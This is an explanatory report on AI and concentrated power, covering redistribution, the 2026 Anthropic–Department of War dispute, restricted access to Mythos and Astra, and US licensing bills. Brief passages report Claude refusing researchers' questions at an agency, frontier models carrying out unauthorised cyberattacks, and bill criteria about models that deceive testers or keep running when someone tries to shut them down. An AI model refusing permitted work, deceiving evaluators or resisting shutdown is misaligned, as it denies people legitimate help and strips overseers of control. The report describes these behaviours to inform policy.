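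Waller himself said that innovation alters existing power relationships in unsettling ways, and that people are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies. Personal computers took about 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones six. Barr warned that rapid change would make it hard for workers to adjust. Even if AI eventually makes almost everyone richer, a few years of high unemployment could let the owners of AI companies gain political advantages they would be reluctant to give up.

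### Whether governments could share the gains

Democracies can tax the people AI makes rich and distribute the money to everyone else. In April 2026, The Nation published Khanna's case for this. He supported a proposed one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, and had proposed federal legislation to raise $4.7 trillion by taxing billionaires and another $2 trillion from corporations. That much revenue could replace many lost wages.

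Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would solve the concentration of wealth but further weaken citizens' influence over the state. A government that depends on taxpayers has to listen to them. If most citizens instead depended on the government for their income, they would no longer have that economic leverage, and the government could pressure them by threatening to cut their payments.

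Pensioners show that depending on the state does not by itself make people powerless while elections are free. Most do little paid work and depend on public money, yet they have great political influence in many democracies because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and have parents of their own, so politicians who cut pensions also anger people on whom the economy depends. Nobody knows how secure such payments would be if the economy no longer depended on most adults' work.

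Owning a share of the economy may protect people better than receiving a payment. Basu proposes a universal basic share, which would entitle ordinary people to part of the profits of the global economy instead of a minimum income. National wealth funds and public stakes in AI companies are based on similar reasoning. A future government could still confiscate or dilute the shares, but taking away property that people already have is usually harder than letting a benefit fall behind inflation.

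Basu warns that capital flight could devastate the economy of a country that introduced his plan alone. The United States might be at less risk than most countries, because so many of the leading companies and their owners are there. A country that only buys AI from abroad would have few AI profits to tax, and redistribution within the United States would not help that country's displaced workers.

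### Whether competition is enough

Barr said that strong competition among AI companies had so far kept access fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. The number of leading developers in the United States and China and the supply of open-weight models support his view. Customers who dislike one supplier's prices or rules can usually switch to another.

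This competition may not last, because high fixed costs could drive some of these companies out or into mergers. The leaders might also stop selling their strongest models and use them to compete with their own customers. Companies would then still compete to sell weaker models, but the owners of the best ones would keep their advantage.

Even lasting competition would solve only part of the problem. It lowers the price of AI, which helps consumers and small businesses but also gives employers more reason to replace workers. If 50 AI companies competed in an economy that needed almost no human labour, none would have much monopoly power, but workers would still receive a very small share of total income. The gains would go to consumers through lower prices, and to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, electricity and chips. Antitrust enforcement could keep one company from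 dominating AI, but it would not restore workers' bargaining power if companies no longer needed their labour.

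## The 2026 disputes over who controls the strongest models

In 2026, the US government and the leading AI companies had to settle who could use the strongest models and for what purposes. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of its model Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld some of their models' most dangerous abilities from the public and chose who could use them.

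### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

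In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then ordered similar wording in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The company's chief executive gave a separate reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a clause permitting every lawful use would not prevent that.

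Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI made too many mistakes. He accepted that weapons which select and attack targets without a person involved might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department on improving the AI's reliability, but the department had not accepted.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise national security systems, and cut it off from the department and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.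 Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential.

Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that the department sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made virtually no progress on either issue. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. The department gave itself up to six months to phase out Claude.

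Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Title 10 procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
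|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit (appeals court) |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The department's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied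 it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The D.C. Circuit majority instead asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), though it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act also required malicious intent.

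The courts also gave the evidence different weight. Lin noted that when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refusals in 2025, it was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. This largely addresses the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle. It does less to address fears about the next version, which Anthropic would train. The department tests each new model before using it, but no test covers every situation.

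For now, the department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat. Lin had struck down the other designation in August, as *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) describes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

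### A check on the state or a private veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, not unelected technology executives. His argument is strongest on surveillance, because how far a government may watch its citizens is a political question and nobody elected Amodei to answer it. A company with different values could use the same kind of contract to block operations that most voters support.

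The department had some evidence for the charge of a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of Anthropic's two limits. That would have given a private company a decision to make during an operation. But the call would have allowed an exception to a ban, leaving the department freer than under the ban alone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

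Anthropic's supporters saw a company refusing to help the state do something dangerous. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) describes the designation as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, had filed briefs on Anthropic's side. A supplier's refusal can restrain a government much as a soldier's refusal to obey an order can. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic could also claim relevant expertise, because a developer knows a good deal about where its model fails.

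A refusal to sell amounts to a veto only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Amodei had offered to help the department switch providers. Anthropic therefore could not block any use that another company's model could support.

The same competition made Anthropic's limits a weak protection for the public. Anthropic's refusal does not make Americans safer from surveillance if a rival agrees to all lawful uses. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor. If only one company had a good enough model, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the government would have a stronger case for forcing it to comply.

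Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, so it could have responded to the disagreement by only ending the contract. Hegseth instead punished Anthropic by telling thousands of potential customers to have nothing to do with it. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

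This supports nonplus's view that a government has the means to restrain a powerful AI company, but it also shows that officials can use those means against a critic. The courts offered some protection. In March, Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the measures. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, because it did not want to manage the department's supply of AI during an active military conflict. Courts would show this kind of restraint most often in wartime, when a government may also have the most reason to demand unrestricted AI.

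Support for Anthropic crossed political lines. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Technology trade groups, which also filed a brief, had their own interest in the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposed any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

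On the other side, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. When a company describes its product as a danger to everyone, it is easier to argue that the state should control it.

Congress could make the decision instead of the company or the secretary. By July 2026, a defence bill included language that would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress would still need to pass a separate law to determine what surveillance the government may carry out with AI from companies that accept its terms.

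### Restricted access to Mythos and Astra

While the department was removing Claude, some government agencies were getting access to a stronger Anthropic model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview to defend computer systems. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a security risk weeks before. Lin thought this collaboration was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

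Anthropic limited access because of the danger of cyberattacks. In June, Amodei warned that Mythos presented "very real risks" to cybersecurity (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). A model that finds software flaws can help owners repair them or attackers exploit them. If defenders get the model first, they have time to make repairs. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to selected users.

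The more recipients a model has, the more likely it is that at least one will misuse it or let someone steal access to it. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of doing so, independent of the others. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 500, it is above 99%. If better vetting cut each recipient's risk to 0.1%, the chance with 500 recipients would again be about 39%. Careful vetting can therefore allow much wider access at the same overall risk, though nobody knows the true probabilities.

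Limited access also gives recipients an advantage over everyone else. A large bank with early access can repair its systems while a small one remains exposed. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw might keep it secret and use it against foreign computers, leaving others who run the same software at risk. An organisation that relies on the model also has a reason not to criticise the company that supplies it.

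The advantage lasts until another developer releases a comparable model or the first developer opens access. It may last only months, but exclusive access is one of the risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. Adding recipients reduces this danger less than it seems to if one company can cut them all off.

A developer could reduce its influence over who gets access to a model by publishing its criteria and letting outsiders hear appeals from organisations it rejects. Neither step would answer the complaint in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. The company would still have decided by itself to build the model, even if the list of recipients were fair.

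A June 2026 executive order made the federal government's access to frontier models voluntary, so a developer can decline. Legal review before release would require a different kind of rule. In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can threaten its other business, as Hegseth had threatened Anthropic's. Early access also lets the executive branch learn first what a model can do. Congress, the courts and the public find out only if officials or the developer tell them.

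### What Altman and Gates said about the industry's power

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, leaving nobody else with a say. He thought this could happen if people who feared AI escaping human control agreed to give up "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who wants governments to regulate AI more.

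Altman's argument deserves attention whoever he had in mind. Restricting a dangerous technology usually means deciding who may have it, and the restrictions on Mythos did give a selected group an advantage. But Altman runs one of the companies that might hold this power, and a warning against trading liberty for safety is convenient for a developer facing new rules. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, though it released two open-weight models in 2025. It also restricted Astra's cyber capabilities, which is the kind of trade Altman warned about.

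He also told Senra that AI was about to produce a boom in small businesses. Someone who starts a business with ChatGPT may gain independence from an employer but gets no say in how OpenAI builds or releases its models. Altman's concern would be more credible if he gave outsiders authority over some of those decisions, including ones that could cost OpenAI money.

Amodei's refusal in February passed that test of cost, since he risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and a great deal of other business. The department claimed that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity, and the refusal may have won the company admirers. Taking that risk is good evidence that Amodei meant what he said, but it does not establish that he should be the one to decide.

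In an interview that The Economist published on 3 December 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said history would be "stunned" by the power that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk hold, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*. He argued that individual companies could no longer moderate the technology and that the government had to step in. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei* adds that he described a culture of impunity among technology executives and called for strategic alignment with China. The Anthropic dispute supports his claim about individual companies, because Anthropic refused two uses of its model but could not keep the department from turning to a competitor.

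Gates conceded in August that he might be a flawed messenger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He is extremely rich, and in 2000 a federal court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran the company. He said that he knows the industry from the inside and no longer has a company's profits to pursue, having left Microsoft's board in 2020. His experience of a monopoly case could make him better able to explain how technology companies use power.

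The three executives Gates named in December all run competitors or partners of Microsoft, and he had avoided criticising Microsoft by name in August, so the size of his remaining stake in the company may be relevant. His policy proposals are better evidence of his sincerity than his choice of whom to criticise. GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words* lists new institutions to manage the transition, a category of jobs reserved for humans, and a tax on the purchase and use of AI and robots. The tax would also fall on Microsoft's AI customers.

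## Licensing the training and release of AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves in 2026 who could use their models' most dangerous abilities. Under a licensing system, a public authority would make that decision. As of early December 2026, no American law required frontier developers to get a licence. One bill before Congress would require one, while several others would let the government examine a model but not refuse it.

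### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. It could use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate testing bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that much work, and 50,000 such chips would take about 23 days. Few organisations have that many chips, so a regulator could identify most applicants in advance.

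Computation is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. If better methods cut the computation required by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This stops an official from widening the rule alone, but it also makes the rule slow to update.

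The alternative is to define the models by what they can do. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model. But a developer might not know whether its model was covered until after training and testing it, and the officials who designed the tests would have more discretion over whom to regulate.

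The developer would then apply, with evidence about how it trained the model, how it protects it from theft and what its own tests found. The regulator or an approved outside laboratory would run further tests to see, for example, whether the model can break into computer systems, help make a biological weapon or deceive its testers. The regulator could then refuse the licence, grant it or grant it with conditions, such as allowing general release but limiting the hacking abilities to vetted users.

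After release, the regulator would monitor the model through incident reports, inspections and new tests when the developer made major changes. It could revoke the licence if the developer broke the conditions or a new danger emerged. Revocation works for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a regulator would probably be stricter with these models before release. Stricter rules would restrict one of the main options for people who cannot afford to train a model or do not want to depend on a company that has trained one.

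The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on an application. Until 1962, American drug law approved applications automatically in that case. Automatic approval could let dangerous models through if the regulator were short of staff, but without it, officials could block a company by never answering.

### Licences to train and licences to release

When a regulator decides whether to license the training of a model, it can judge only the developer's plans, security and record with earlier models, because the model does not exist yet. It could also require the developer to pause training at set amounts of computation and run tests. A licence to release the model comes after training, when the regulator can test the finished product.

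A release licence does not cover what a developer does with a model inside the company. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an unreleased model for its own research or planning without deploying it. The company would still have to take part in the government's testing programme, but the bill does not empower the government to forbid internal use.

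This gap affects both safety and the concentration of power. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups called for models to be examined more before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. They complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Exclusive access to a model is also a risk factor for an AI-enabled coup. If a regulator took a year to approve a model's release, the developer's staff, and perhaps some officials, could have it to themselves during that time.

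A training licence would cover internal use too, since a developer cannot use a model that it is not allowed to train. But it would restrict research before anyone knew whether the result was dangerous, and it would give the licensing authority a confidential list of every large AI project in the country. A narrower rule could let developers train freely but require them to report and test a model before their own staff used it widely. This would give officials less control over research but leave some risk during training.

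### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

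*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, developed the idea in more detail. It proposed registration and reporting rules so that regulators could see what developers were doing, a process for setting safety standards, and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. The companies would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

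Later proposals were mostly weaker. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to Senator Hassan's office. Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill, introduced in September 2025, no longer required a licence. A developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data or model parameters on request, but could then release the model even if the tests went badly.

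The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress recommendations, based on the test results, on standards, certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a commentator's review of the bill, argues that the bill already creates a regulatory scheme in practice, because it requires information to be provided and sets penalties for failing to do so.

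The bill is unusual in treating some effects of concentrated power as something to test for. Its list of adverse incidents includes a significant erosion of civil liberties or economic competition. A laboratory test seems unlikely to predict either, since both depend on who controls the model and what rivals do. The energy secretary would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation, which would move control from companies to the executive branch.

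Warner's bill of July 2026, the Secure AI Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), describes this as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The agency could offer guidance but could not require changes or forbid the release. The bill does not specify what happens if the agency fails to finish its tests in time, or how to resolve a dispute over the results. It would also create a public registry of frontier models, so outsiders could see which models the law covered.

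In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the government would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, not the models themselves. The commerce secretary could step in only when a developer's activity presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". An emergency order could then suspend development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer could therefore proceed unless the government showed a danger, whereas under a licence it would first have to show that the model was safe.

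The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a release licence. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules, and advanced systems would need the department's approval before deployment, the Associated Press reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the rules were in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

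| Bill | Introduced | What a developer would have to do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Take part in federal testing before release | None if the developer takes part |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | July 2026 | Give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release | None if the developer gives access |
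| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | July 2026 | Undergo independent audits and report incidents | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | September 2026 | Get federal approval before deployment | Refusal of approval, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

The reach of the Sanders–Casar ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)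 that frontier models already write internal code for their developers and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The ban might therefore cover existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it would be much narrower if a model had to meet all of them.

Warner also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create a safety board with the power to evaluate models before release. In late September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing for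 the bill.

Cruz was negotiating a different bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test models. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the negotiators also discussed a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe model. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

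None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its new members take office in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even if all the Democrats voted together, they would need four Republican votes.

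President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A modest testing bill might attract them, especially since Cruz told WFTV (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*) that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. A licensing requirement for every frontier model is much less likely to become law before 2029.

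### The rules that already exist

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over general-purpose models without requiring a licence. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a large company's worldwide revenue. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

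China comes closer to requiring a licence for release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment covers political content as well as other harms. A government with the power to refuse chatbots on safety grounds can misuse it to block those whose answers it dislikes, which is one reason to write the permitted grounds for refusal into law.

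American states have mostly chosen transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle serious risks. California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follow this approach. Illinois's law also requires independent audits, which make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company can still release a model without the state's permission.

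The legislators behind these three laws have asked leading companies to go beyond them and make an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office.

Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily let the federal government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. By early August, the administration had finished the framework for these reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that it had not disclosed what the framework contained. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and submitted edits. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask for details.

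In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors who assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. Even if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model, the accord gives no official the legal power to stop its release, so the companies still decide whether their models are safe enough.

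### Whether licences would protect large companies

The main objection to licensing is that it would strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If thousands of organisations rely on three licensed models, a flaw in one affects a large part of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse, for example by improving cyber defences.

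Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the training organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would leave full access to powerful models with a few companies and governments, while everyone else got a restricted version or nothing. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Under this approach, the law applies only after someone has misused a model. That is adequate for fraud, where courts can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but much less so for a biological attack.

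A licence could favour large companies because of the cost of compliance. If a licence cost every company $10 million in staff, tests and legal work, that would be a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's.

| Company's annual revenue | Licence cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% |

The burden on the smallest company is a thousand times heavier than on the largest. Fixed fines have the same effect. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is less than 2% of the largest company's annual revenue in this example, but after three weeks the smallest would owe more than its annual revenue.

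Delay also costs smaller companies proportionally more. If a company with $20 million in revenue depended entirely on one new model, a 21-day wait would cost it about 6% of a year's sales. If the new model accounted for a tenth of the larger company's sales, the same wait would cost that company about 0.6%. That is still about $115 million, so the largest developers also have good reason to dislike slow reviews.

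Comparing the cost of a licence with a company's revenue exaggerates the burden in one respect, because a company earning $20 million would need investors to fund a frontier model. If they gave it $1 billion for training, a $10 million licence would add 1% to the cost. The training cost would keep out far more competitors than the licence would. This is the best reply to the objection, provided that the law covers only models on that scale.

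Representative Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the Act covered only a handful of companies developing the most powerful models, not start-ups, because it tied coverage to heavy spending on AI research and development. Research spending is a better test than revenue, since a well-funded laboratory may train a frontier model before it sells anything.

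A compute threshold does not always protect small companies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but does not define the phrase. A company of ten programmers that adapted a large open-weight model for hospitals might have to join the federal testing programme, even though somebody else trained the model. An explicit exemption for modifications that use little computation would solve most of the problem. It would have to exclude modifications that remove safety features, because these can also use little computation.

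If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, a company just below that level might avoid growing or sell itself to a larger one that already had a licence. Lawmakers could instead phase in the duties, starting with basic reporting rules and adding the full tests later. Public testing would also help small companies. If a government laboratory did $8 million of the work in the example without charge, the smallest company's bill would fall from 50% of revenue to 10%.

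### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

No country has licensed frontier models long enough to show how licensing affects competition, so the best evidence comes from other regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effects in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) by tracking more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, that each website used.

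In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers than the small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from companies owned by Google and Facebook. The overall change disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

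Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect on new products in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the missing apps might have misused personal data, so the drop in apps probably overstates the loss to consumers.

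These studies support the objection but do not prove that it holds for AI. The GDPR applied to businesses of almost every size, while most licensing proposals would cover only a few developers. The high cost of chips and training has also concentrated the AI industry without any licensing. A rule that adds little to those costs cannot affect who enters the market as much as the costs themselves do.

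The websites chose their suppliers themselves, and may have dropped small ones for fear of being held responsible for their mistakes. A hospital or bank might likewise buy only from licensed AI developers, even if the law exempted smaller ones. Regulators could reduce this effect by letting exempt companies volunteer for the public tests, so that small developers could show customers the same evidence as large ones.

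### Who would influence the regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it regulates. It can happen even if every company can afford a licence. The firms know more about their models than officials do, can hire those officials later, and have more to gain from each rule than any member of the public does. Talk of superintelligence may add to their influence, because it draws attention to dangers that few people outside the companies can assess.

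The voluntary framework gives some grounds for concern because three of the companies it covers commented on a draft that the public had not seen. Regulators often consult companies, and it is proper to ask an AI developer whether a test is practical. But when the draft is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the edits improved or weakened the tests.

Leading AI companies have also proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to King & Spalding. That organisation regulates American stockbrokers, who fund it through fees. An industry body could hire experts quickly and pay them well, but it would give the largest developers the most influence over its rules unless the law limited their seats and required a public agency to approve the rules.

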